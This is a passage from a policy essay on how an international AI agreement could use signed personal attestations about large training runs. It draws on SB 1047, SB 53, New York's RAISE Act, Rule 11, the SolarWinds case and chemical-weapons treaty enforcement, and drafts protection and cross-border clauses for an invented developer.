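In 2024 California's legislature tried to make senior people at AI developers personally certify compliance with SB 1047, a bill covering models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million. The 5 June draft of the bill, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), required the chief technology officer or a more senior officer to sign a yearly certification under penalty of perjury. The certification also had to specify what hazardous capabilities the model had or might reasonably have, and assess the risk that the developer's safety protocol would not prevent harm.

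The California Legislature's draft of 8 April applied the threat of perjury to a developer's claim that a model was safe enough to be exempt from most of the bill's duties. The June draft extended it to the yearly certification. Both drafts protected a developer that made a good-faith error about the exemption, if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it complied. The June draft gave no similar protection to the officer who signed the certification.

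In a letter signed by roughly 140 AI start-ups, the start-up accelerator Y Combinator objected that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software", according to Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California’s AI safety bill*. Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's sponsor, called this "categorically false" in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024). He wrote that perjury requires knowingly making a false statement, so a good-faith mistake or a wrong prediction about a model would not count.

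The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) replied on 2 August in *Senate Bill 1047* (2024). It accepted that Wiener was generally correct about perjury but argued that the certification required officers to state things that nobody could state precisely. It said officers would have to decide which risks to mention and how to describe them, and might fear prosecution for leaving out a severe but unlikely outcome. Their lawyers would therefore advise them to include "a litany of risks", which would make the certifications less informative.

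Wiener was right to reject the claim that developers could go to jail for failing to foresee misuse. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) adds that prosecutors rarely charge perjury and convict even less often, because intent is hard to prove, though it also notes a worry that an ambitious prosecutor might use the clause aggressively. Signers still had another reason for caution. The June draft had no knowledge qualifier, so the Penal Code's rule against swearing to what one does not know would have applied, as it does to the state's privacy certifications. An officer who swore without qualification that a large organisation had complied would have taken a real, if remote, risk.

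A more persuasive objection concerned the duties behind the signature. Developers had to implement protections that were "appropriate in light of the risks", and *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk* pointed out that even leading researchers disagree about which protections are appropriate. This duty resembles the very vague rule in the table, with a criminal penalty attached. An AI agreement avoids much of this difficulty if signers certify whether a run passed 10²⁶ operations, because that is a question of quantity rather than a judgement about safety.

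Legislators amended the bill on 19 and 22 August, and it passed the Assembly by 48 to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, according to LegiPlex (2024). The California Legislature's final text kept the officer's yearly signature but dropped the penalty of perjury. It required the officer to describe how they had verified compliance, including the materials reviewed and the testing done, and to give contact details for any third parties they relied on. Brookings reports that California's standard civil liability for lying in government documents replaced the perjury penalty, and doubts the change mattered much because perjury convictions are so rare.

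The final text may have been better for a verifying body than the June draft. It dropped a punishment that prosecutors would seldom have used and added a description that somebody could check every year. An officer who had reviewed nothing would have had to admit it or make up a description.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he objected that it regulated only the largest and most expensive models and did not consider whether a system was used in high-risk settings. He did not mention perjury or the officer's certification, so the veto is little evidence of whether executives would have signed, and none ever had to. Many of the loudest objections also came from investors and start-ups, which Wiener said the bill would not cover. Andreessen Horowitz disputed this, but either way a founder's fears are a poor guide to what the chief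 technology officer of a large developer would do.

### Good-faith exceptions in California and New York

California's next attempt, SB 53, became law in September 2025. It penalises the developer and does not depend on a named officer's oath. The act bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts those "made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances", as *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* explains. Legislators added the exemption during the bill's passage and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis by the California Assembly.

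New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* contains almost the same ban and the same exemption. A large developer can owe up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). According to the National Law Review, an earlier version covered only statements that a developer "knowingly" made.

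The exemption is narrower than it looks, because a statement has to be both sincere and reasonable. Under a "knowingly" standard, a manager who never opened the job log could safely declare that there had been no large run. Under the final wording, the same manager might be sincere but would also have to show that making the claim without opening the log was reasonable.

The loophole reopens if "the circumstances" means only what the manager had been told, which a developer can control, but not if it also includes what the manager could easily have checked. The New York text does not specify which reading is correct or who must prove that a statement was reasonable. An AI agreement can settle both points by defining a reasonable statement as one made after following the listed inquiry steps, and by requiring the signer to produce the evidence file.

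A second New York bill, the State Legislature's *A. 11636* (introduced in July 2026), would make unreasonable statements easier to notice by requiring large developers to hire an outside verifier every year. The verifier would report whether the developer's statements about catastrophic risk contradicted the verifier's findings, and the attorney general could read the full report. A contradiction would not prove bad faith, but the developer would have to explain it. Employees can also expose false statements. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that workers in California can now report large developers' materially false statements about their safety frameworks.

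Penalties for false statements can also encourage silence. Readers of *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* debated whether the law's ban on false statements would make developers say less about catastrophic risk. One reader thought the penalty was good as long as the law also forces developers to say enough. The head of compute's statement meets that condition, because its wording is fixed and the signer must list the unexplained operations every quarter.

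### Lawyers, compliance officers and a security chief

The longest American experience with a signed duty to inquire comes from Rule 11, the federal court rule on which EPA modelled its air-permit wording. The courts introduced the duty in 1983 and required judges to punish violations. In 1993 they softened the rule, so judges may now choose whether to punish, and lawyers have 21 days to withdraw or correct a filing after an opponent threatens to seek sanctions. Lawyers may also mark particular claims as ones they expect to support with evidence after further investigation.

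The committee that drafted the 1993 change explained that parties had sometimes been reluctant to abandon a doubtful claim, because doing so might look like evidence of a violation. The strict rule therefore discouraged some of the corrections it should have produced. Justice Antonin Scalia objected to the change, arguing that lawyers could now file reckless claims and withdraw them without penalty if anyone complained.

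The Federal Judicial Center, the courts' research agency, surveyed judges under both versions of the rule. In 1990, about four in five wanted to keep the strict version. In 2005, 87% of the 278 respondents preferred the softened version, and 85% thought that groundless lawsuits had not increased since 1993. Judges seem to like whichever version they are using, so these surveys cannot show which works better. The Center also counted disputes over the strict rule in five district courts and found them in only a small share of cases. That count is closer to a measurement of the rule's effects, but it cannot include sound lawsuits that lawyers were too afraid to bring.

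Since 2022, when a company settles a criminal case, the US Justice Department may require its chief executive and chief compliance officer to certify, at the end of the settlement's term, that its compliance programme is reasonably designed to detect and prevent violations. The mining and trading company Glencore accepted this requirement in May 2022. Compliance officers objected that they would risk prosecution over programmes whose budgets and staff they did not control, and that good candidates might avoid the job. The department answered that the requirement was meant to strengthen compliance officers, because a company that needs their signature has to give them information and listen to their concerns.

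The objections and the department's answer were both predictions, and both could be right about different companies. A required signature gives an officer leverage if the officer can refuse to sign without losing the job, but otherwise it mostly adds risk.

The case that most alarmed security officers began in October 2023, when the SEC sued the software company SolarWinds and Timothy Brown, its head of information security. Russian hackers had used the company's software to enter its customers' networks, including those of US government agencies. The SEC accused both SolarWinds and Brown of misleading investors about the company's security. It also stated in its complaint that executives had relied on sub-certifications Brown signed about security controls.

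In July 2024 a federal judge dismissed most of the case but let the SEC pursue claims that a security statement on the company's website contradicted problems Brown knew about. In November 2025 the SEC dropped the remaining claims and said that its decision did not necessarily reflect its position on other cases. Those claims alleged knowing deception, so the case is weak evidence that regulators punish honest mistakes. But Brown spent two years as a defendant before the case ended without a finding against him, and a safe harbour that applies only after a trial would not have spared him that.

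In 2024 the security company Proofpoint surveyed 1,600 chief information security officers. About two thirds said they were worried about personal liability, and about seven in ten said they would not join a company that did not insure its directors and officers. Respondents gave up nothing by answering this way, and the survey does not show how many people actually turned down a job.

The effects of the Sarbanes-Oxley reforms on company boards are better measured. James Linck, Jeffry Netter and Tina Yang reported in 2009 that insurance premiums for directors and officers doubled and that directors' pay rose significantly, especially at small companies. New directors were less likely to be serving executives and more likely to be lawyers, consultants, financial experts or retired executives. The reforms also increased demand for outside directors and gave them more work, so fear of liability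 was only one possible cause of these changes. The study supports the prediction that people want more pay for riskier posts, but it does not show that honest people left and reckless ones stayed. That second claim matters most for an AI agreement and has the least evidence behind it.

### What each protection costs in deterrence

A protection that makes signing safer for everybody may also reduce the risk of being careless. The table compares four rules, using the same figures as before. The last column shows how large the additional penalty for skipping an inquiry would have to be to make asking cheaper, if auditors check 10% of signers and always recognise a skipped inquiry.

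| Rule for a false result | Careful signer's average penalty | Average penalty for a signer who never asks | Extra penalty needed for a skipped inquiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 units, whatever care the signer took | 0.5 | 2.5 | Above 6 |
| 100 units, with a safe harbour for documented steps | 0.025 | 2.5 | Above 1.25 |
| 20 units for anyone who did not lie | 0.1 | 0.5 | Above 22 |
| 100 units, which the developer or an insurer pays | 0 | 0 | Above 26 |

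Of these protections, only the safe harbour strengthens the incentive to ask questions, because it lowers the risk for careful signers alone. Cutting the penalty for everyone, or letting someone else pay it, helps careless signers more than careful ones.

The advantage depends on telling a real inquiry from an empty one. The token inquiry described earlier costs 0.2 and finds one run in ten. If it passes for a proper inquiry half the time, its average total cost is about 1.5, against 2.6 for a careful inquiry. Auditors who check 10% of signers and recognise half of the token inquiries would need a penalty above 22 to outweigh that difference. The safe harbour should therefore depend on the contents of the evidence file, such as the follow-up questions and the comparison of records, rather than on a signed checklist. The United Kingdom's regime for senior managers in finance offers another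 model, in which the regulator has to show that a manager failed to take reasonable steps.

Protecting signers from retaliation weakens deterrence even less. If the agreement could ensure that a signer who reported a run lost 10 units instead of 40, the average loss from a careful inquiry would fall from 2.6 to 1.4. With the safe harbour also in place, a signer would then expect to lose less by asking than by not asking, even if nobody audited them. Few laws against retaliation work that well, since an employer can find other reasons to pass somebody over, but a smaller reduction would still help.

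The same protection should cover a signer who refuses to sign. But if a refusal had no consequence, a dishonest developer could have all its signers refuse every quarter. A refusal should therefore trigger an inspection of the developer. The signer should also give written reasons, which would help inspectors distinguish a frightened manager from one who knows about a run.

A right to correct matters most to a signer who discovers a missed run after signing. Under strict liability, a signer who reports the run loses 40 units for the report and 100 for the false statement. A signer who stays silent has a 50% chance of losing 100, an average of 50, unless the agreement adds a penalty for concealment. If the agreement waives the false-statement penalty for prompt corrections, the signer loses only 40 by reporting, which is less than the average loss from staying silent. Scalia's objection applies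 here too, because a signer could skip the inquiry and correct the statement only when inspectors start asking. A correction should therefore count only if it is made before inspectors start asking, and it should never excuse a skipped step in the inquiry.

Penalties can still vary with fault. Misreading a power bill while comparing the records is less serious than never comparing them, and knowingly lying is worse than either. Setting the penalty for never comparing the records far below the penalty for lying would be a mistake, because a signer who stayed ignorant on purpose would claim only to have skipped the comparison.

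Insurance and indemnity (an employer's promise to cover an employee's losses) are most useful for legal costs. Brown's case shows how long an accusation can last, and few managers could pay lawyers for two years. Covering those costs while the case is open protects honest signers without leading careless ones to expect that someone else will pay the penalty. A developer could still quietly repay a fined signer through a bonus, so the worst breaches should also carry a ban from signing or from managing chips, since no insurer can serve a ban for the signer.

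### The protection clause for the invented developer

The head of compute would add this to the quarterly statement:

> Nobody at the developer has pressed me to sign this statement or to leave anything out of it.

The agreement would add these terms:

A signer who took every required step in good faith faces no personal penalty if the statement about banned runs proves false. To claim this protection, the signer must produce an evidence file that shows the steps, unless the developer has withheld or destroyed it. To deny the protection, the verifying body must then prove that a step was missing or empty, or that the signer knew of or suspected the run and did not report it. It must decide within six months. The protection does not cover the developer. Although the signer is treated as knowing what the listed records show, an honest mistake in comparing them brings only a small fine if the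 file shows that the signer made the comparison. Skipping a step brings a larger penalty, and a knowing falsehood brings the largest penalty and a ban from managing covered chips.

A signer who learns that a statement was wrong must correct it within ten days. If the correction arrives before the verifying body raises the matter, the signer owes no penalty for the error, but remains liable for a skipped step or a knowing falsehood. A signer may refuse to sign by sending written reasons to the verifying body, which must then inspect the developer. The developer may not dismiss, demote or otherwise punish a signer for an honest refusal, exception or correction. If it takes any such action within two years, it must prove that it had another reason. The developer must pay the signer's legal costs as they arise and may insure against them, but the signer must repay them after a final finding of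 a knowing falsehood. Neither the developer nor an insurer may pay a signer's penalty for a skipped step or a knowing falsehood.

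## Giving the attestation force across borders

Under the protection clause, a signer who lies pays a penalty and may no longer manage covered chips. The verifying body could not impose either sanction itself, because it has no courts or police and treaties bind states rather than employees. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) already has this problem. It wants AI companies to work with it because their tools could help people design harmful chemicals. But it cannot compel a private company in San Francisco to submit its model evaluations, as Tech Policy Press' *The World Has Arms Control Regimes* points out. The head of compute can be punished for a false attestation only if the country where he or she works has made it an offence.

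### How a chemical treaty reaches a plant manager

The OPCW's treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention, shows how a duty can pass from a state to a person. Article VII requires each state to pass criminal laws forbidding people and companies on its territory to do anything the Convention forbids states to do. Those laws must also cover the state's citizens abroad. Each state sets up a national authority to deal with the OPCW, and tells the OPCW which laws it has passed.

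States must also declare certain activities of their chemical industries, using information from the companies. US regulations make a plant's owner, operator or senior manager responsible for submitting its declaration and a certification form to the Commerce Department. The government uses these filings to prepare the national declaration. A manager has no direct duty to the OPCW, but one who knowingly lies in a filing has made a false statement to the US government, which is a federal crime whether or not a treaty is involved.

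An AI agreement could use the same chain, but the signed statement should go directly to the verifying body, with a copy to the government. A government summary would probably leave out the exceptions, just as doubts get lost when reports pass through several layers of management.

More than twenty years after the Convention took effect, dozens of its members still lacked laws covering all the basic measures. National laws can also weaken a treaty. According to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), the Convention lets members demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" of any facility in another member state, with no right of refusal, though nobody has yet used this power. The US law that implements the Convention nevertheless allows the president to refuse an inspection that may threaten national security.

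National courts then decide what the law means. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), prosecutors used the chemical weapons law against a woman who spread irritant chemicals on a rival's car door, mailbox and doorknob, causing a minor burn. The Supreme Court held that the law did not cover her conduct. The decision was sensible, but it shows that a court can read a treaty offence more narrowly than its words suggest. An AI agreement should therefore supply the wording of the offence and its definitions, and should let the verifying body comment on each national law before the agreement takes effect there.

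The treaty should also name false attestation as an offence. Article VII requires states to criminalise the activities that the Convention prohibits, but leaves them to decide how to punish a false declaration. A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants to halt the development of AI much smarter than humans, has the same gap. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would require each country to penalise prohibited research, but the article does not require a penalty for lying about it.

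### If the home country does not prosecute

In the earlier cost example, a penalty above 30 units made asking questions worthwhile for a signer. That figure holds only if every signer whom auditors catch pays the penalty. If prosecutors in the signer's home country pursue only one case in ten, the penalty has to exceed 300 units, and if they pursue none, no penalty is high enough.

A treaty could let other countries prosecute instead, but this would be dangerous. In December 2018 Canada arrested Meng Wanzhou, the finance chief of the Chinese company Huawei, at the request of the United States, which accused her of misleading a bank about Huawei's business in Iran. China detained two Canadians days later. All three went home in September 2021, after Meng reached an agreement with US prosecutors. If every signer risked arrest when traveling abroad, few sensible people would sign, and governments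 would have an excuse to seize each other's executives.

Leaving prosecution to the country where the signer works would be safer, with the other parties responding if that country fails to act. Baker and colleagues suggest that ambiguous findings should lead first to a request for clarification and then to a focused investigation. Arms-control treaties have often handled such requests through a permanent commission, but no such forum exists for AI declarations. The notification system that the United States and China discussed in September concerns AI incidents that threaten national security (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). If a country still refused to act, the other parties could count the developer's attestation as missing, which would trigger an inspection. They could also withhold benefits. Wasil and colleagues note that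 the OPCW supports its members' peaceful uses of chemistry, and suggest that an AI agreement could similarly provide for sharing safe applications of AI.

National regulators would still do much of the daily work, and some answer to the government they are supposed to check. *Local Detours on a Narrow Path*, an essay on treaty enforcement in China, says true regulatory independence is unrealistic there, but that competence, transparency and oversight are plausible goals. It cites civil nuclear power, where international inspectors work alongside two Chinese agencies. That arrangement can produce reliable technical checks when the government wants the industry to comply, but it is less reassuring if the government wants to hide something.

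### "Every reasonable effort"

Governments also like to limit their statements to what they can find out. An example is the Additional Protocol, a 1997 model agreement that gives the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) more information and access than ordinary nuclear inspections do. Under Article 2, a state must declare research on the nuclear fuel cycle that uses no nuclear material if the state funds, specifically authorises or controls it, or if somebody carries it out on the state's behalf. When others do such research on sensitive subjects like uranium enrichment, Article 2.b asks the state only to make "every reasonable effort" to tell the IAEA what the work is and where it takes place.

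The division reflects what a government can be expected to know. It has records of its own grants and licences, but a private laboratory may do calculations or test equipment without telling any official. An unqualified promise would put an honest state in breach because of work it did not know about, and some governments may have lacked the legal power to compel private researchers to disclose their work. Negotiators were also trying to persuade countries to accept far more scrutiny than before, so accepting incomplete information about private research was probably better than insisting on a stricter text that fewer countries would sign.

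The IAEA can accept a qualified declaration because it has other ways to learn what a state is doing. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), it identifies suspect sites mainly through tips from national intelligence agencies, which appear to be irreplaceable. The Protocol also lets inspectors visit any location in a state, with a couple of qualifications. A qualified declaration would be much less useful without that access.

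An AI agreement should copy the division between what a state controls and what it might discover. It should not copy the undefined standard of effort, which would cause the same arguments that "reasonable inquiry" causes in air permits. It also should not depend entirely on who funds or controls the work, since a government can use a nominally private company for a project it wants to distance itself from.

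The number of chips at a site would be a better dividing line. At the rate in the example, 1,000 chips perform about 3.1 × 10²⁴ operations a quarter and would need eight years to reach 10²⁶. A government could reasonably be expected to know about every site on its territory with more chips than that, so it could make an unqualified statement about those sites. For smaller sites, it would promise to take listed steps, such as checking import records and asking chip sellers who their customers were. Those steps matter because several small sites could work together on one run.

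### One statement in two languages

In September the White House and the Chinese State Council used different names for the incidents they had agreed to discuss. A signed statement with criminal penalties needs much closer agreement on wording, because each country's courts will apply the version in their own language. Under the general law of treaties, versions in different official languages carry equal weight unless the parties agree otherwise.

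Knowledge standards are especially hard to translate. US courts usually read "knowingly" to require actual knowledge or wilful blindness. Chinese criminal law often uses *mingzhi*, literally "clearly knowing", which official interpretations of some offences have extended to what a person should have known. If a treaty treated the two words as equivalent, a manager who carelessly overlooked a run might be guilty in Beijing but not in San Francisco. The treaty should replace both words with its own definition of the signer's knowledge, and lawyers from both countries should test translations of that definition on the same hypothetical cases.

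Numbers and physical objects cause fewer problems across borders than legal standards do. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers, examines how goals for AI governance can become "concrete, checkable claims". It discusses verification based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, and cautions that the mechanisms vary in maturity. The paper's abstract does not mention personal attestations, but its focus on checkable claims suits them. "We develop AI responsibly" could mean almost anything in Chinese or English, whereas "No unlicensed training run passed 10²⁶ operations" leaves only a few terms to define. A Chinese and an American inspector could check the second statement against the same chip inventory.

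### When the signer's own government orders the breach

Suppose the government of the head of compute's country secretly orders the developer to carry out a banned run and classifies the project. Prosecutors there will not charge anyone for denying that the run took place. A truthful entry in the exception schedule might itself be a crime, since both the United States and China punish people who reveal state secrets without permission. China's Data Security Law also forbids organisations from giving data stored in China to foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies unless the authorities approve. Someone who refuses to sign might face consequences much worse than losing a job.

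The treaty can remove some of the legal obstacle by requiring each party to authorise truthful entries in advance. A government that is already breaking the treaty would probably ignore this requirement. But the requirement would help in the more ordinary case where a ministry uses some of the developer's chips for lawful secret work, and the developer's lawyers advise the signer to leave that work out of the attestation.

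A general exemption for secret work would be far too large. If the ministry used 20,000 of the invented developer's 100,000 chips, those chips could perform about 6.2 × 10²⁵ operations in a quarter, six times the ceiling on unexplained work. The signer should report the number of chips and operations, and leave the details to inspectors with security clearance. If the government does not admit the inspectors, the work should count as unexplained. Scher and colleagues would make a similar allowance for military and intelligence data centres, with more automated monitoring and less physical access for foreign inspectors, but would still have the sites verified. They acknowledge that treating these sites differently could look unfair.

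None of this will stop a government determined to break the agreement. Scher concludes that attestations would be cheap but "ineffective against a highly competent adversary", and that is right if the aim is to stop such a government or to detect its project from signatures alone. Attestations are better suited to established, generally law-abiding companies. Even so, if a government orders someone to sign a false statement, that statement can be useful to the verifying body later.

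Iraq's false declarations to United Nations inspectors in the 1990s committed it to a story that they could test. Iraq denied that it had made biological weapons. Inspectors compared its account with suppliers' records and found that it had imported far more material for growing bacteria than its hospitals could use. In July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had run an offensive programme. The next month Hussein Kamel, who had overseen Iraq's weapons programmes, defected to Jordan, and Iraq then admitted that it had filled weapons with biological agents. A head of compute's statement would give inspectors a similar account to test, covering particular chips and dates. It would also identify somebody to question if that person later left the country or the government fell.

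Interviewers can also draw fixed questions from the statement, such as who supplied the job records, whether anyone changed a draft, and why the unexplained total fell between two quarters. Because they ask every signer the same questions, they do not reveal whom they suspect, and a government has less reason to fear that they are looking for unrelated secrets.

Being asked to sign a lie may also prompt someone to report it. If 25 people know about a secret run and each has a 1% chance of reporting it within a year, the chance that at least one does is about 22%. If the government has to tell ten more people because the agreement requires their signatures, the chance rises to 30%. If signing a lie makes each of those ten three times as likely to report the run, the chance rises to 43%.

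These figures are invented and calculated as if each person decides independently, but one arrest could silence everyone else. If vetting and surveillance cut each person's chance of reporting to 0.1%, the chance that at least one of the 35 reports is only 3.4%. A government could also replace reluctant signers with loyal ones. In a state-ordered breach, the signature's value therefore depends largely on whether the people who know can reach the verifying body safely.

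### Interviews, reports and refusals

Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention may interview a facility's staff, but representatives of the inspected state attend and may object to irrelevant questions. These rules protect the state's secrets, but they also make it nearly impossible for an employee to accuse the state. MIRI's draft, by Scher and colleagues, has a similar weakness. It would have the United States and China interview researchers, and would let the researcher's home state oversee the interview to prevent misconduct. An online version of the treaty's *Article IX* instead has the international body conduct the interviews and does not mention oversight by the home state. Scher and Thiergart call for neutral locations with guarantees of privacy and safety, and consider such interviews highly feasible within a year.

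Privacy has to be real for this to work. In 2002 the UN Security Council gave weapons inspectors in Iraq the right to interview people without officials present and to take them and their families abroad. By early March 2003 the inspectors had asked 38 people for private interviews, and ten had accepted on the inspectors' terms. The refusals turned out to be poor evidence of a breach. Many outsiders suspected that the others were hiding weapons, but Iraq had no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons. People may refuse to speak alone with foreigners simply because they fear what will happen afterwards.

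The whistleblower programme in Baker and colleagues' paper would make such meetings routine. The developer would regularly send relevant employees to a nearby building that the verifier had secured. Everyone would stay equally long, so a long visit could not expose anyone with something to report. Employees would read their employer's declarations about their work on a computer whose screen neither side's supervisors could see. The verifier would use a fingerprint of the file to check that these declarations matched the ones the employer made elsewhere.

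An employee can contradict a declaration without knowing that it hides a breach. For example, an engineer who remembers a job on 8,000 chips would notice if the developer had declared 5,000. Baker and colleagues would limit the verifier's questions to an agreed list, and employees could tell the developer if the verifier pressed them for trade secrets. The developer might send impostors or leave out the employees who know most. The verifier could check publication records and test whether the people sent knew what their jobs required, and anyone in a misleading group could report the deception.

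Attestations would make these visits more useful by giving engineers a specific claim to confirm or dispute. Before asking any questions, the verifying body should show them the page that their team lead or the head of compute signed. It should also ask what the page leaves out.

Several proposals offer rewards or refuge to people who report a breach. Scher cites the SEC's whistleblower programme, which pays 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid over $2 billion since 2010. A verifying body that collected no fines would need a separate fund. Baker and colleagues suggest paying only when other evidence confirms an allegation, so that employees do not invent allegations for the money. They also doubt that rewards and asylum would be enough if a government made a major effort to compartmentalise the work and secure its employees' loyalty.

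MIRI's draft has the most detailed protection. It covers people who report the "falsification of declarations", along with relatives and close associates who help them or are at risk. Countries would have to offer them asylum and safe passage, and confidentiality agreements could not stop them from speaking. Mistreating them would violate the treaty. But a promise of asylum helps only someone who can leave and stay away. Hussein Kamel returned to Iraq in February 1996 after accepting assurances that he would be safe, and was dead within days.

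The draft protects people who provide credible information about a violation. Someone who declines to sign without giving a reason has provided no information, so they may not be covered. An AI agreement should protect the refusal itself. It should also waive the earlier requirement for written reasons when giving them would be illegal or dangerous, because a letter to a foreign body could be used to convict the person who wrote it. Inspectors following up on a refusal would then have to establish whether the person was afraid or knew of a breach.

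An inspection needs approval, however. MIRI's paper requires consensus in an executive council that initially consists of the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own sites. The online version of *Article X* requires only a majority, so no single member of a larger council could block an inspection. Under both versions, the host country must grant access within 24 hours. It would be better for a missing signature to trigger an inspection automatically than to require a vote.

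Of the proposals compared here, only Scher's 2026 paper explicitly suggests personal attestations. Organisations at high risk of conducting prohibited research would periodically submit statements that no such research was active or planned. These would come from, for example, at least five employees in different divisions. Scher models the statements on the Sarbanes-Oxley certifications. Using several divisions is a good idea, because a government or company hiding such research would have to deceive or recruit people who do not share a manager. But each employee should certify only facts about their own work, as the invented developer's team leads do.

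### The cross-border clause for the invented developer

The head of compute would add this to the quarterly statement:

> I understand that a knowing falsehood in this statement is a crime in the country where I work.

A named senior official would sign a separate statement for the government:

> This government did not order, fund, authorise or control any unlicensed training run that passed 10²⁶ operations during the quarter, counting its operations in earlier quarters. No such run took place at any site in this country with more than 1,000 covered chips. This government took the agreed steps to look for such runs at smaller sites, and lists below any it found and anything it could not establish.

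The agreement would add these terms:

Before the agreement takes effect in a country, that country must make it a crime to knowingly sign a false attestation or to pressure somebody else to sign one. It must use the agreement's definitions and safe harbour, apply the law to officials, and send the text of the law to the verifying body for comment. A person who signs because of a serious threat commits no offence, but whoever made the threat does. Only the country where the signer works may prosecute the signer. If that country does not investigate a referred case within six months, the other parties may treat the developer's attestation as missing.

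The parties must approve each language version of the forms and definitions, and each version carries equal weight. Signers must receive the forms in a language they read well. If two versions conflict, the verifying body must correct them, and no signer may be punished for reasonably relying on either version.

The signed statement goes directly to the verifying body. Each party must authorise signers to report the number of chips and operations used in secret work, and any work that inspectors with security clearance cannot examine counts as unexplained. The verifying body may interview any current or former signer or sub-certifier in private, at a place it secures, and abroad if that person asks. Every signer must have such an interview at least once a year, and all routine interviews must be the same length. Governments may review the standard questions in advance but may not attend.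 Employees may read and dispute any signed statement about their own work.

A signer may refuse without giving reasons if giving them would be illegal or dangerous. A refusal, or the replacement of a signer during the quarter, triggers an inspection of the developer, with no vote required. The verifying body must offer the signer a private interview within 30 days and may not treat the refusal as proof of a breach. The parties must offer asylum and travel documents to signers and relatives who are in danger because of a refusal or an honest report. A government that punishes any of them for the refusal or report breaches the agreement.
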